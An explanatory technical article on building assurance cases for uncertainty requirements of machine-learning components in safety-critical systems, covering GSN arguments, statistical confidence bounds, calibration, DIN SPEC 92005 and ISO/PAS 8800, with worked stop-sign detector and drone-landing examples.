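# Assurance cases for machine-learning uncertainty requirements in safety-critical systems

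## What an assurance case is and what an uncertainty requirement asks

Some systems that can injure people have parts built with machine learning, such as the camera software that finds pedestrians for an automatic brake. The behaviour of such a part, called a learned component, comes from a model that developers train on examples rather than from rules that programmers write. No amount of training makes a learned component right every time, so a developer who builds one into a safety-critical system needs uncertainty requirements, which set how often the component may err and how well it must indicate how uncertain its outputs are. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets these requirements. Engineers call it a safety case when its top claim concerns safety.

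### The argument and its parts

The usual definition of an assurance case comes from the 15026 series of standards, published jointly by ISO, IEC and IEEE. Part 1 of the series, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines it as an "auditable artefact" that provides "a convincing and sound argument for a claim", from tangible evidence and within a given context. "Sound" has its meaning from logic, that every premise is true and the conclusion follows from the premises. The previous edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), was less demanding. It required a "reasoned, auditable artefact" in support of a top-level claim, and it listed the contents as claims about properties, arguments that link evidence and assumptions to the claims, the evidence itself, and a justification for the choice of top-level claim and method of reasoning. Papers from 2026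 still quote the older wording, and its list remains the better guide to what an assurance case contains.

Statistical evidence can soundly support a claim that states its uncertainty. A claim in the 15026 sense limits the value of some property, and it can also limit the uncertainty about whether the value stays within those limits. No test can prove that a detector misses fewer than 5% of stop signs, but a test can establish this at 95% confidence if the claim includes that confidence level. Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), gives examples with numbers, such as a memory board that fails less than once in a thousand years of use, and one without a number, that a safety panel considers all hazards appropriately managed.

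Developers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for assurance cases. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) define its elements in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. A goal is a claim that needs justifying. A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into sub-goals. A solution is evidence, such as a test result, that directly supports a goal. An assumption is a condition taken as true. One type of arrow marks support, and another attaches an assumption or other context to the element it qualifies.

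Suppose a car maker wants to make a claim about a stop-sign detector. The claim uses a limit of 5%, which is far too lax for a real car but keeps the arithmetic simple. The maker intends the detector for public roads in Germany in daylight, and these conditions are its operating domain.

| Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | In its operating domain the detector misses fewer than 5% of stop signs, at 95% confidence | (top) |
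| Assumption A1 | The car uses the detector only on German public roads by daylight | G1, as context |
| Strategy S1 | Argue from a test on unseen images and from the quality of those images | G1, as support |
| Sub-goal G2 | The test result puts the miss rate below 5%, at 95% confidence | S1, as support |
| Sub-goal G3 | The test images represent the operating domain and have correct labels | S1, as support |
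| Evidence E1 | Test report: 1 miss in 100 images of stop signs | G2, as support |
| Evidence E2 | Record of how the team sampled the images; a second person's check of every label | G3, as support |

G1 holds only if G2 and G3 both hold, but the notation doesn't specify this. Herd and colleagues point out that GSN leaves experts to judge whether a goal needs all of its sub-goals or any one of them, how far an assumption applies, and how to handle conflicting evidence. The 15026 series also leaves much to judgement. Part 2 prescribes a structure but no particular notation, and it explicitly places no requirements on the quality of the contents, so a case can conform to it and still be a bad argument. For machine learning, developers can use published templates such as AMLAS, a University of York method that follows the component through its development.

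### Why give a learned component a failure probability

IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety functions, sets a target failure rate for functions that run continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a target failure probability for those that act on demand, such as a manual safety shutdown. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, explain why engineers do not set such targets for software. A relay wears out unpredictably, but a program given the same input in the same state returns the same output, so a bug causes a failure every time its conditions arise and at no other time. Engineers call this systematic failure, and they traditionally address it by avoiding faults, finding and removing them, and designing the system to tolerate any that remain.

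A trained network is also deterministic, so if it misses a stop sign in an image, it will miss it again whenever it is given the same image. The randomness comes from the road, because nobody knows which images the camera will capture. The failure probability of a learned component is therefore the probability of encountering an input in operation on which the model is wrong.

One could define the same quantity for ordinary software, and Kläs and colleagues accept that systematic faults of every sort add to a system's overall failure rate. They give two reasons why the number is especially useful for a learned component: faults very probably remain after development, and good techniques exist for estimating how often operation will trigger them. An earlier overview, *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018), gives background to the first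 reason. Developers can specify only part of the behaviour they expect, and a trained model's internal structure rarely follows human intuition, so reviewers cannot inspect it for bugs as they would code. The second reason depends on the test data being representative. A team can run a detector on a hundred thousand pictures and count the misses, but the count is informative only while the pictures resemble what the car will encounter.

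A numerical target alone can also be too lenient. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning about a risk so small that people have always accepted it without any warning. Even a warning that often fails to sound is then an improvement, so the target may be low enough for a developer to meet while leaving easily fixed faults in place. They therefore pair the target with a second line of argument, that the developer has reduced faults as far as reasonably practicable.

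### Doubt about an output and doubt about the argument

"Uncertainty" has two meanings in this field. Output uncertainty is the likelihood that a particular output of the learned component is wrong. For example, when the detector finds no stop sign in a foggy picture, there might be a 30% chance that the picture contains one. Assurance uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about whether the assurance argument is complete and valid.

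Part 2 of the ISO/IEC/IEEE series identifies three sources of doubt in an argument, and all three could arise in the stop-sign case. The inference may fail if the software in the car is a later version than the one the team tested, because G2 and G3 could then both be true and G1 false. The context may be imprecise, since "daylight" might or might not include dusk with a low sun. The evidence may be weak if the second labeller saw the first one's labels and simply agreed. Engineers call a stated reason for doubt a defeater. For example, "The hundred images show only twelve different signs" would be a serious defeater against G3.

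Output uncertainty can be high when assurance uncertainty is low, and vice versa. A detector that errs on one night image in five has high output uncertainty at night, but a careful test may leave little doubt about that error rate. If a detector makes no errors in a sloppy test, the result suggests low output uncertainty but leaves much doubt about whether that is true. Herd and colleagues use the term assurance confidence for trust in the validity of the argument itself. They propose to calculate it by giving each element of a GSN diagram shares of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. The calculation is exact, but some of its inputs are human judgements. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, argue that a case needs qualitative argument as well as quantitative evidence.

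Researchers commonly divide output uncertainty by its cause into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model. A low-contrast night image or a person half hidden behind a van causes aleatoric uncertainty because the input lacks information, and more training cannot restore it. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* attributes epistemic uncertainty to training data that do not cover the whole range of possible inputs, so that the model has to interpolate or extrapolate. A detector that was never trained on snow-covered signs has epistemic uncertainty about them, and adding such images to the training data reduces it. The division depends partly on the equipment, because a better camera can remove uncertainty that more training images cannot.

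Kläs sorts the causes differently, into three layers. The innermost is model fit, the error that remains even when inputs are good. The next is data quality, the extra error from poor inputs such as blurred or dark images. The outermost is scope compliance, which is whether the car is using the model where its makers intended. A model tested on German signs is out of scope in the United States. It can also fall out of scope in Germany, which introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. These layers are more useful for an assurance case because each needs its own evidence. Model fit needs a test on representative images, data quality needs measurements of the image while the car is driving, and scope compliance needs a check on where and when the car drives.

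### A limit on how often the component fails

An uncertainty requirement can limit the probability of failure, specify how good the component's uncertainty estimates must be, or specify what the system must do when uncertainty is high.

Kläs and colleagues illustrate the limit with a stop-sign example. They first define the safety-related failure, the kind of wrong output that can lead to a hazard, as reporting no stop sign when there is one. The requirement is, in substance, that such a miss must occur without a warning on fewer than 0.2% of images with a stop sign, at a confidence level of 99.99%. False alarms do not count against the limit, and neither do misses that the component marks as possibly wrong, so meeting the limit depends partly on the quality of the warnings.

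The confidence level is there because a test is a sample. A detector with a true miss rate of 6% can get through a hundred images with no misses, by luck. A one-sided binomial bound allows for such luck by a simple piece of reasoning. Take the number of misses in the test and ask how high the true rate could be before so few misses became implausible. At 95% confidence, "implausible" means a chance below 5%. With no misses in 100 independent images, the bound is the rate p that solves

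(1 − p)^100 = 0.05,

which gives p = 2.95%. With one miss, the calculation adds up the chance of no misses and the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^100 + 100 · p · (1 − p)^99 = 0.05,

and p comes to 4.7%. This is the number behind sub-goal G2: one miss in a hundred puts the miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence, though the rate in the test was only 1%. A second miss would lift the bound to 6.2% and sink the claim.

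The 95% describes the procedure. If many teams each drew a fresh hundred images and calculated a bound this way, at least 95 in 100 of their bounds would lie above the true rate. A team that wants to be wrong less often needs more images or must accept a looser bound. At 99.99% confidence, a hundred images with no misses support a limit no lower than 8.8%. To support the 0.2% limit with no misses, a team needs 1,497 images at 95% confidence and 4,601 at 99.99%. With 100,000 images, a detector exactly at the limit would miss 200 on average, and Kläs and colleagues calculate that the team must see fewer than 149 misses. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, want the required confidence to match the risk of the whole system.

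The 99.99% confidence accounts only for chance in which images were sampled. It assumes that the developers did not use the test images to build the model, and that the images represent the operating domain, have correct labels and are independent of one another. A hundred consecutive video frames of one sign, for example, are not independent and come closer to one test than to a hundred. The bound is also no longer valid if a team adjusts its model and retests on the same images until a version passes, because the team has then used the test set as training data. Doubts about whether these conditions hold are part of assurance uncertainty, which sub-goal G3 addresses.

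### A demand on the quality of the estimate

Many learned components give an uncertainty estimate with each output, and other parts of the system act on it. IABG, a German engineering company, describes a car park where a camera reads number plates and the driver takes a paper ticket only if the reading is uncertain. This works as long as the camera system does not assign high confidence to wrong readings. To guard against that, a requirement of the second form calls for calibration, which means that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, outputs given a 5% probability of error should be wrong about 5% of the time.

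As Kläs notes, estimates of the likelihood of error have to be checked over a set of outputs. A single output with a stated 10% likelihood of error turns out right or wrong, and either result is compatible with 10%. In an invented example, a team sorts 1,000 detector outputs into ten groups of 100 by their stated likelihood of error, then counts the errors in each group.

| Stated likelihood of error | Errors counted in 100 outputs | Difference from the stated figure |
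|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | +3 |
| 2% | 6 | +4 |
| 5% | 9 | +4 |
| 10% | 12 | +2 |
| 15% | 16 | +1 |
| 20% | 19 | −1 |
| 30% | 28 | −2 |
| 40% | 37 | −3 |
| 50% | 47 | −3 |
| 60% | 55 | −5 |

The estimates predict 233 errors in total, and the team counts 233, so the estimates are accurate on average. But suppose the car relies on every output with a stated likelihood of error of 5% or less. The first three groups should contain 8 errors in 300 outputs, and they contain 19. If the estimates were good, that many errors would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such tests. The detector is overconfident on the outputs the car relies on, and its excess caution in the lower half of the table does not make up for that. A calibration requirement for a safety function therefore has to specify the range of estimates it covers and treat overconfidence as a worse fault than excess caution. *Artificial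 Intelligence* (2024), a specification on uncertainty in machine learning from the German standards institute DIN, has separate clauses for calibration and overconfidence.

Reusing data is a common cause of overconfidence. Kläs warns that estimates derived from the data used to develop a model may suffer from overfitting and so be overconfident on new inputs. The remedy is again to use a set of unseen examples.

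A perfectly calibrated detector can still be useless. One that attached 23.3% to all 1,000 outputs would pass the check with no error, but the car could not use that figure to separate the outputs it should distrust from the rest. Speed also matters, because an estimator that runs the network twenty times on each image may produce excellent figures too late for a moving car. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) observes that each standard technique has its own strengths and weaknesses in estimation quality, generalisation and the computation required. It recommends that developers start from what the use requires and choose an estimator to fit.

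### A demand on what the system does

An accurate warning protects people only if something acts on it, so the third form of requirement concerns the system around the learned component. For example, it might require the car to slow down before the intersection when the stated likelihood of a missed stop sign exceeds 5%. Kläs and colleagues list possible responses, including switching to a second channel whose algorithm is less effective but proven safe, reducing speed, asking the driver to take over, and performing a manoeuvre that brings the car into a state of minimal risk. In IABG's car park, the response is the paper ticket.

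The response is usually conventional software, which engineers can test with standard methods. The threshold is harder to justify. With the detector in the table and a threshold of 5%, the car would slow down for 700 of the 1,000 outputs, and the detector was right in 486 of those. At a threshold of 20%, the car would slow down for only 400, but the number of errors that trigger no response would rise from 19 to 66. No threshold eliminates both unnecessary slowdowns and missed errors, so a developer who writes this form of requirement has to justify the balance between them as well as the mechanism.

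Not every response to uncertainty is available in every system. Rueß and Burton discuss an automatic emergency brake that has to react faster than any human could, so it cannot hand control to the driver. Braking whenever the system is uncertain is not a safe default either, because an unnecessary emergency stop can itself do severe harm.

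## DIN SPEC 92005: requirements on uncertainty estimates

Calibration is one of several properties that an uncertainty estimate needs before a car or a drone can safely act on it. DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification, covers twelve topics of this kind. The 46-page document is in English and was published in March 2024. Anyone can download it for free through its catalogue entry, DIN Media's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024). Uncertainty quantification refers to methods that attach a measure of doubt to a model's outputs.

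IABG, the company behind the car-park example, started the project, and a consortium of experts wrote the text. The deputy chairman was Michael Kläs of the research institute Fraunhofer IESE, who divides uncertainty into three layers, covering model fit, data quality and scope compliance. Kläs recommends the specification in Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, but admits to being "certainly somewhat biased".

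According to *AI at work* (2021), an overview of technical standards for AI, a DIN SPEC does not have the status of a standard but can serve as a basis for one. A full German standard needs consensus among all interested parties, whereas temporary consortia write DIN SPECs and their members approve the text. A DIN business plan for another specification, on charging points in retail car parks, allows four weeks for outside comments on the plan. An assessor can therefore treat DIN SPEC 92005 as advice from specialists, but not as something the whole industry has accepted.

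### The twelve topics of clause 7

Clause 7 of DIN's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024) contains the requirements and recommendations. According to the table of contents, the clause is about four pages long and six of its twelve topics begin on the same page, which leaves room for principles but hardly any for test procedures. Most headings are terms with an established meaning in the field, so they indicate what a developer would have to show. The stop-sign detector again serves as the example.

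"System dependencies" concerns the fit between the estimator and the system that has to run it. In a deep ensemble, a common estimator, a team trains several networks for the same task, runs all of them on each image, and uses their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. If the car's camera delivers 20 images a second, the system has 50 milliseconds for each, but five networks that take 15 milliseconds apiece need 75 when run one after another. Kulaga, in *Introduction to Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, notes that a small drone may similarly be unable to run an ensemble of large models, and that developers often have only a finished model they cannot retrain, which rules out other methods. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network designed around the time limit. It adds few parameters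 to an existing pretrained network so that it runs fast enough during a landing. The evidence for this topic would be a list of the system's requirements for the estimator, with timings from the hardware the car will carry.

"System integration", the last topic in the clause, covers how the rest of the system handles the estimate. Suppose the car should slow down when the estimated probability of error exceeds 5%. A team can feed in a value of 6% and check that the car slows down in time, then withhold the estimate and see what the car does. Such tests catch simple but dangerous mistakes, such as one module sending the probability that an output is right and the next treating it as the probability that the output is wrong.

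"Situation awareness" presumably means that the estimate changes with the circumstances of each output. Fraunhofer IESE lists a 2019 paper by Kläs and Sembach on "situation-aware" estimates as scientific background. In a hypothetical test, a detector makes 16 errors in 800 daytime images and 40 errors in 200 night images. An estimator that attached the overall error rate of 5.6% to every output would be accurate on average, but it would understate the night rate, which is 20%. To show situation awareness, a team has to report results separately for each kind of situation, and it needs enough images of each.

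The next two headings are single words, "Sources" and "Factors". Sources are the causes of uncertainty, and a figure elsewhere in the document covers "sources and layers", probably close to Kläs's three layers. A developer could list every source and record which part of the system deals with it. The detector's own network will not reliably detect use outside the operating domain, so the developer would have to list another safeguard for that source. Factors are most plausibly the measurable conditions that raise or lower uncertainty, such as rain, darkness or distance to the sign. The evidence for factors would be an analysis of how the error rate changes with each one, and proof that the car can measure it while driving. A rain sensor that only reports "wet" or "dry" may not be enough if the detector works in drizzle but fails in a downpour.

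"Separation of concerns" is a software engineering term for giving each module one job. Here it favours an estimator separate from the detector, as in the uncertainty wrapper of the document's traffic-sign example, so that a team can retest or replace one without rebuilding the other. An architecture diagram would support this claim, as would a test in which switching off the estimator leaves the detector's outputs unchanged. However, an estimator outside the network may lack information that the network computes internally. Separation also doesn't guarantee independence, because both parts can contain the resulting errors if a team develops them from the same mislabelled images.

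The topic "Agnosticism" concerns model-agnostic methods, which work with any type of model because they use only its inputs and outputs. The document also describes model-specific methods, so this topic is unlikely to rule them out. A developer could show agnosticism by running the same estimator with two different detectors. The estimates would need a new calibration test for each detector, since a method that runs with any model is not necessarily accurate with every model.

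### From statistical confidence to human understanding

"Statistical confidence" concerns the limited data behind the error estimates themselves. Suppose the test set includes only 20 snowy images and the detector gets all of them right. The observed error rate in snow is zero, but by the same binomial bound that applies to a whole test, the true rate could be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence. With 1,000 snowy images and no errors, the bound would be 0.3%. Reporting the bound instead of 0% shows this difference and gives more conservative estimates in rare conditions, where the team has less data.

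Splitting the data into groups also makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. If a team calculates ten separate bounds at 95% confidence each, the chance that all ten hold may be only about 60% when the groups are independent. Setting each at 99.5% restores at least 95% for the whole set, but it requires looser bounds or more images. Evidence for this topic therefore has to include the number of examples behind each estimate, the confidence level, and whether that level applies to one estimate or to all of them together.

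The detector whose 1,000 outputs fell into ten groups shows why "Calibration" and "Overconfidence" are separate headings. Expected calibration error, a widely used measure, is the average gap between the stated and observed error rates, weighted by group size. For that detector it is 2.8 percentage points. The measure ignores the direction of each gap, so an estimator that always overstated the error rate could score the same. It also gives outputs that the car relies on the same weight as those it would not rely on anyway, so it does not reveal the detector's overconfidence on the 300 outputs that the car relies on. At 95% confidence, the true error rate for such outputs could be about 9%.

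Evidence against overconfidence therefore has to come from the outputs that the system relies on. A reliability diagram plots observed rates against stated rates, and overconfident groups all fall on one side of the line of perfect agreement. The document puts its metrics, diagrams and correction methods in Annex B, which it labels "informative", meaning that they are not binding. A developer has to choose among the metrics and defend the choice. A correction might raise the stated 1% to 4% to match the test, but the team then needs new images to check the result.

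Clause 7 separates understanding the results from understanding the approach. Understanding the results matters to whoever has to act on them. If a drone hands control to an operator with the message "uncertainty 0.3", the operator needs to know whether this means a 30% chance that the drone has not found the landing pad or an error of 30 centimetres in its position. A team can test this by showing operators such messages and recording what they conclude. Understanding the approach matters more to the assessor, and suitable evidence would be documentation from which an outsider can recompute the estimate for a given image. With an ensemble, the outsider could easily recompute the disagreement but might still not know why the networks disagree.

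### Landing a drone

The longer of the document's two examples, in Annex C.1, is a drone that lands with the help of a camera. A learned component finds the landing pad in the camera image and attaches an uncertainty to the pad's position. The system then combines measurements from several instruments into one estimate, a process called sensor fusion. One of the figures that DIN lists compares the estimate of the drone's state and its uncertainty over time, with and without the fused camera detections.

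Discussing the safety of the landing scenario, Kulaga explains that an ordinary detector returns only the pad's position, so the drone cannot detect when that position is unreliable. If the detector also returns an uncertainty, the drone can abandon the landing and hand control to a human operator when the uncertainty is too high.

Fusion gives the uncertainty a further role, because it determines how far the drone trusts each instrument. For two independent measurements x₁ and x₂, whose typical errors (standard deviations) are σ₁ and σ₂, the standard method gives each a weight of one over its squared error:

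x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The typical error of the result is the square root of 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). If the navigation system puts the pad 2 metres ahead with a typical error of 1 metre, and the camera puts it 1 metre ahead with a typical error of 0.5 metres, the camera gets four times the weight. The fused estimate is then 1.2 metres, with a typical error of 0.45 metres, which is smaller than that of either instrument alone.

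This holds only if the stated errors are right. If the camera's error estimate is overconfident and its typical error is really 2 metres, perhaps because of glare on the pad, the drone still gives the camera four times the navigation system's weight. The fused position then has a typical error of 1.6 metres, which is worse than navigation alone. The stated error remains 0.45 metres, so a rule to abandon the landing above 0.5 metres would not trigger. If the camera had reported 2 metres, the drone would have given it a quarter of the navigation system's weight. The typical error would have been 0.9 metres, and the rule would have stopped the landing.

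### What the developer has to set and argue

The limit of 0.5 metres is invented, and DIN SPEC 92005 does not set a real one for safety functions. Its scope statement, reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), excludes "uncertainty criteria necessary for safety functions and health protection", such as those for detecting persons in a hazardous area. The exclusion also covers "so-called assistance systems". The document still applies to fields that include medicine, machinery and autonomous mobility. Developers in those fields can use it to decide how to produce and check an estimate, but it does not specify how good the estimate must be to protect someone.

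For example, a factory press may have a camera that should stop the machine whenever a person enters the danger zone. If the developer's hazard analysis allows one unnoticed entry in 10,000 and the detector misses 1% of entries, the uncertainty estimate has to flag 99 of every 100 misses, and the press has to stop on each flag. To support the overall limit at 95% confidence with no unflagged miss in the test, the team needs 29,956 independent entries. The developer has to set the tolerable rate, the share of misses to flag and the confidence level, then argue that together they make the press safe enough. A general specification cannot supply these numbers, because they depend on how badly the press can injure a hand and how often people come near it.

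IABG's *AI Assurance*, a description of the company's consulting services, is consistent with this division of labour. IABG offers to help clients define metrics, thresholds and release criteria based on a system's operating context.

The specification's table of contents has no heading on assurance cases or on how to show conformity. The ten documents that DIN lists as references include a guide to measurement uncertainty and a standard on risk management for medical devices, but not the 15026 series on assurance cases or IEC 61508. A developer can still use the specification's twelve topics as sub-goals in an assurance case, for example "the estimate is not overconfident for outputs on which the car relies". The developer must supply the goal above them and the argument that leads from a good estimate to a tolerable risk. Without that argument the case has a large gap, because a detector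 could do well on all twelve topics and still correctly report a 30% likelihood of error on every second image.

### The international project

ISO and IEC are developing an international document on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 25223, and registered the project on 6 August 2024. IABG describes DIN SPEC 92005 as the foundation for this document and expects development, which it leads, to last until early 2028. In June 2026, the Serbian standards institute (ISS) still listed *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. The German government is funding a 30-month project to support the work, described in Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty*.

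DIN's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* lists a joint working group on functional safety and AI as the responsible committee, so safety functions are a natural subject for the new document. Its published scope does not repeat the German exclusion, but it does not commit the document to providing safety criteria either. The scope is wider in other ways, covering AI systems in general and every stage of their life cycle.

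The proposal, which the British standards body BSI published for comment as *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, closely follows the German document's order of clauses. It gives two reasons for including requirements: the importance of the concepts and "the need of objectively verifiable criteria". Practitioners have noticed the same need. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty Estimation for (High-Risk) AI Systems*, which advertises help with the problem, reports that it is often unclear what counts as compliance with standards and that this delays approval.

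A criterion is objectively verifiable if two assessors with the same evidence must reach the same verdict. "The estimates are calibrated" does not qualify, because one assessor might accept an average gap of 2.8 percentage points and another might not. A verifiable version would be "The expected calibration error is at most 3 percentage points in a test of 1,000 images." The stop-sign detector would meet this criterion even though it is wrong more than twice as often as stated on the outputs that the car relies on. Verifiable criteria would settle disputes about compliance, but a developer would still have to argue that meeting them makes the car safe.

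## ISO/PAS 8800: why the developer writes the argument

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives guidance on the assurance argument itself. It applies to AI in the safety-related functions of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO can issue a PAS, or "publicly available specification", with less agreement than a full International Standard needs. It sells the 172-page document for 227 Swiss francs.

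The specification extends two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function is not good enough for the situation, such as when low sun blinds a camera. A learned component can be dangerous in both ways. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional software around it, such as a program that resizes the camera images, stays under ISO 26262.

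### What clause 8 covers

Clause 8 covers assurance arguments in six pages. After general requirements, it addresses the context of the argument, categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and the evaluation of the finished argument. Annex B adds a 14-page example of an argument structure. The annex is informative, so developers may structure their arguments differently.

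A claim such as "The detector misses fewer than 5% of stop signs" is hard to judge without context. The developer has to state where the car drives, how fast, and what the rest of the vehicle does with each detection. Hazard analysis is outside the specification's scope and is done at the vehicle level under the two older standards. The argument for a learned component therefore starts from safety requirements that the vehicle's developers have already allocated to it.

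The categories of evidence probably relate to the causes of failure, because the specification proposes a causal model of how an AI system's shortcomings arise. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) had earlier defined four categories of evidence on a similar basis. For a stop-sign detector, a count of misses in a test is direct evidence about the failure rate. An experiment in which misses increase as the sun gets lower is evidence about a cause, and a comparison with and without a lens hood is evidence about a remedy. The developer could not tell from the count alone whether the detector would cope with a sunnier region.

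Burton and Herd describe a gap between what a developer needs to show and what the developer can measure, which is why an argument needs both numbers and words. Ideally, the developer would show that for every input *i* that meets the assumptions *A*, the output of the model *M* satisfies the safety guarantee *G*. No model is perfect, so the realistic aim is to show that *G* holds with a high enough probability across the operating domain. The developer cannot measure that probability directly, only a property *P*, such as the share of signs detected, on a finite sample of inputs. To infer from *P* that *G* will hold on the road, the developer has to claim that the sample represents the road and that *P* is a good stand-in for *G*. A confidence bound allows for chance variation in the sample, but no calculation shows that the share of signs detected is the right thing to measure.

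An assessor has to find the steps in the argument that most need justification. ISO's August 2024 draft provided for this in Annex B with assurance claim points, which mark steps in a GSN diagram that need their own supporting arguments. The developer writes these arguments separately to keep claims about the car apart from claims about the reasoning. Burton and Herd apply claim points to context, inference and evidence, the same three sources of doubt that the 15026 series identifies. In one of their examples, people may disagree on what counts as a pedestrian. One remedy is to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not.

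If the argument is not convincing, the developer has to change the component, the evidence or the requirement and repeat the evaluation. Under clause 14, this cycle continues after release. Skoglund and colleagues list reasons a requirement may have to change, including a lack of suitable test data and a model that does not generalise to new conditions. The vehicle's designers can then restrict where the car operates or add a second type of sensor.

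### Refining a requirement to manage uncertainty

Clause 9.5.2 is titled "Derivation of refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty". Refinement is necessary because vehicle-level requirements rarely specify the conditions in which a learned component errs. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification recommends deriving AI safety requirements from inputs including the functional requirements, the definition of the input space, safety analyses, and shortcomings found during operation.

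Hawkins (2025) lists the binding requirements for this step in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, BSI's worked example of the whole process. Each refined requirement must trace to an allocated safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. The developer must justify the refined requirements as reasonable, and must report any part of the input space where the component does not meet them so that the vehicle's designers can compensate.

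An invented case shows how refinement works. Suppose the vehicle-level analysis allows a detector to miss 1% of stop signs without a warning. Tests show that it misses 1% in ordinary light but 10% when the sun is low, and that 5% of signs appear in low sun. The overall miss rate is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%,

which is too high. The developer could add a check that recognises low-sun images and makes the car slow down. If the check catches 90% of them, unflagged misses fall to 0.95% + 0.05% = 1.0%. The limit on misses has led to a refined requirement that a team can test separately: recognise at least 90% of low-sun images. This result leaves no margin, however, and the share of signs in low sun is itself an estimate that could be wrong for a car sold in Spain.

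Annex G of the draft also has a heading on calibration and uncertainty quantification, among the measures a developer can take in training. The text under it is about a page at most and is informative rather than normative, so a developer who relies on runtime estimates will find more help in DIN SPEC 92005.

### The work products in BSI's example

Each phase of development must produce work products, which are documents and other results that become evidence in the assurance argument. Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, goes through them for a camera system that recognises traffic signs on British roads.

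| Phase | Work products | Content in the traffic-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Input space definition, AI safety requirements, known insufficiencies | Operating domain and image format; limits on missed, false and misplaced stop signs |
| Design | Architecture, development process, implemented component | An object-detection network called YOLO, with a log that justifies each choice |
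| Data | Dataset lifecycle, safety analyses, dataset requirements | Requirements on the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of the images |
| Verification and validation | Verification report, integrated system, validation report | Tests on images from people who did not develop the model, including synthetic fog |

Hawkins starts from the number of missed stop signs that the vehicle-level analysis permits per 1,000 miles, then uses the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement for single images. The component must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. It must report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres of their true position.

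Hawkins then combines all three into one requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, reflects how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes fit the signs. Combining them is convenient for developers, but it weakens the link to safety. Suppose the car works out the distance to a sign from the width of its box, and a sign at 80 metres is 18.75 pixels wide. A box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall still overlaps the true box by 90%, which is a good fit by the usual standards. Yet it puts the sign 4 metres too close, far outside the 1.2-metre limit.

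Hawkins recognises that the developer has to justify the threshold. For a safety argument, the developer needs to show that a model which violates the distance requirement would also fail the precision requirement, because only then does passing the precision test imply that the positions are good enough. Hawkins instead proposes showing the reverse, that a box poor enough to violate the precision requirement also violates the distance requirement.

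The data requirements raise similar questions. The team has about 52,000 images with 43 classes of sign, all from Germany, and it removes the signs that do not exist in Britain. The target vehicle uses a different camera, which Hawkins considers acceptable because it has comparable performance and the same resolution. The data must also include images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Hawkins lists levels for each feature, which give 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 classes, more than the number of images. Many combinations may not be viable, but the developer would have to justify each exclusion. Hawkins fills some of the gaps with synthetic images, so the argument also needs evidence that artificial rain affects the model as real rain does.

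In the verification phase, the chosen model maintains the required precision until the artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. The robustness requirement covers fog up to the level "high", but a reader cannot tell from the number whether 0.5 counts as high. Hawkins mentions the possibility of renegotiating the requirement so that the system only has to operate up to a certain level of fog. None of the example's numerical requirements has a confidence level. A developer would have to add confidence levels before using the test results as the earlier stop-sign case does.

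### Why the specification sets no thresholds

The many binding requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 oblige the developer to define and justify things rather than to reach particular values. For example, every test case must have pass/fail criteria, which the developer chooses. ISO explains in the introduction that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would bring residual risk down to an acceptable level. It attributes this to the wide range of applications and the rapidly evolving state of the art. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for an argument that each project makes for itself.

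BSI's original proposal, *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, was for a set of safety principles not restricted to particular techniques or vehicle functions. This broad scope partly explains why the standard cannot give more detail, since a document about stop-sign detectors alone could be more detailed than one about every use of AI in a car.

Targets depend on the function and its surroundings. Suppose a vehicle-level analysis tolerates one missed stop sign per 1,000 miles. In a town where the car passes 200 stop signs in that distance, the detector may miss 0.5% of them. On country roads where it passes 20, the detector may miss 5%. A single figure for all detectors would be too lax in town or needlessly strict in the country. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* argues that what developers can show about safety also depends on the complexity of the task, the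 environment, the data and the model.

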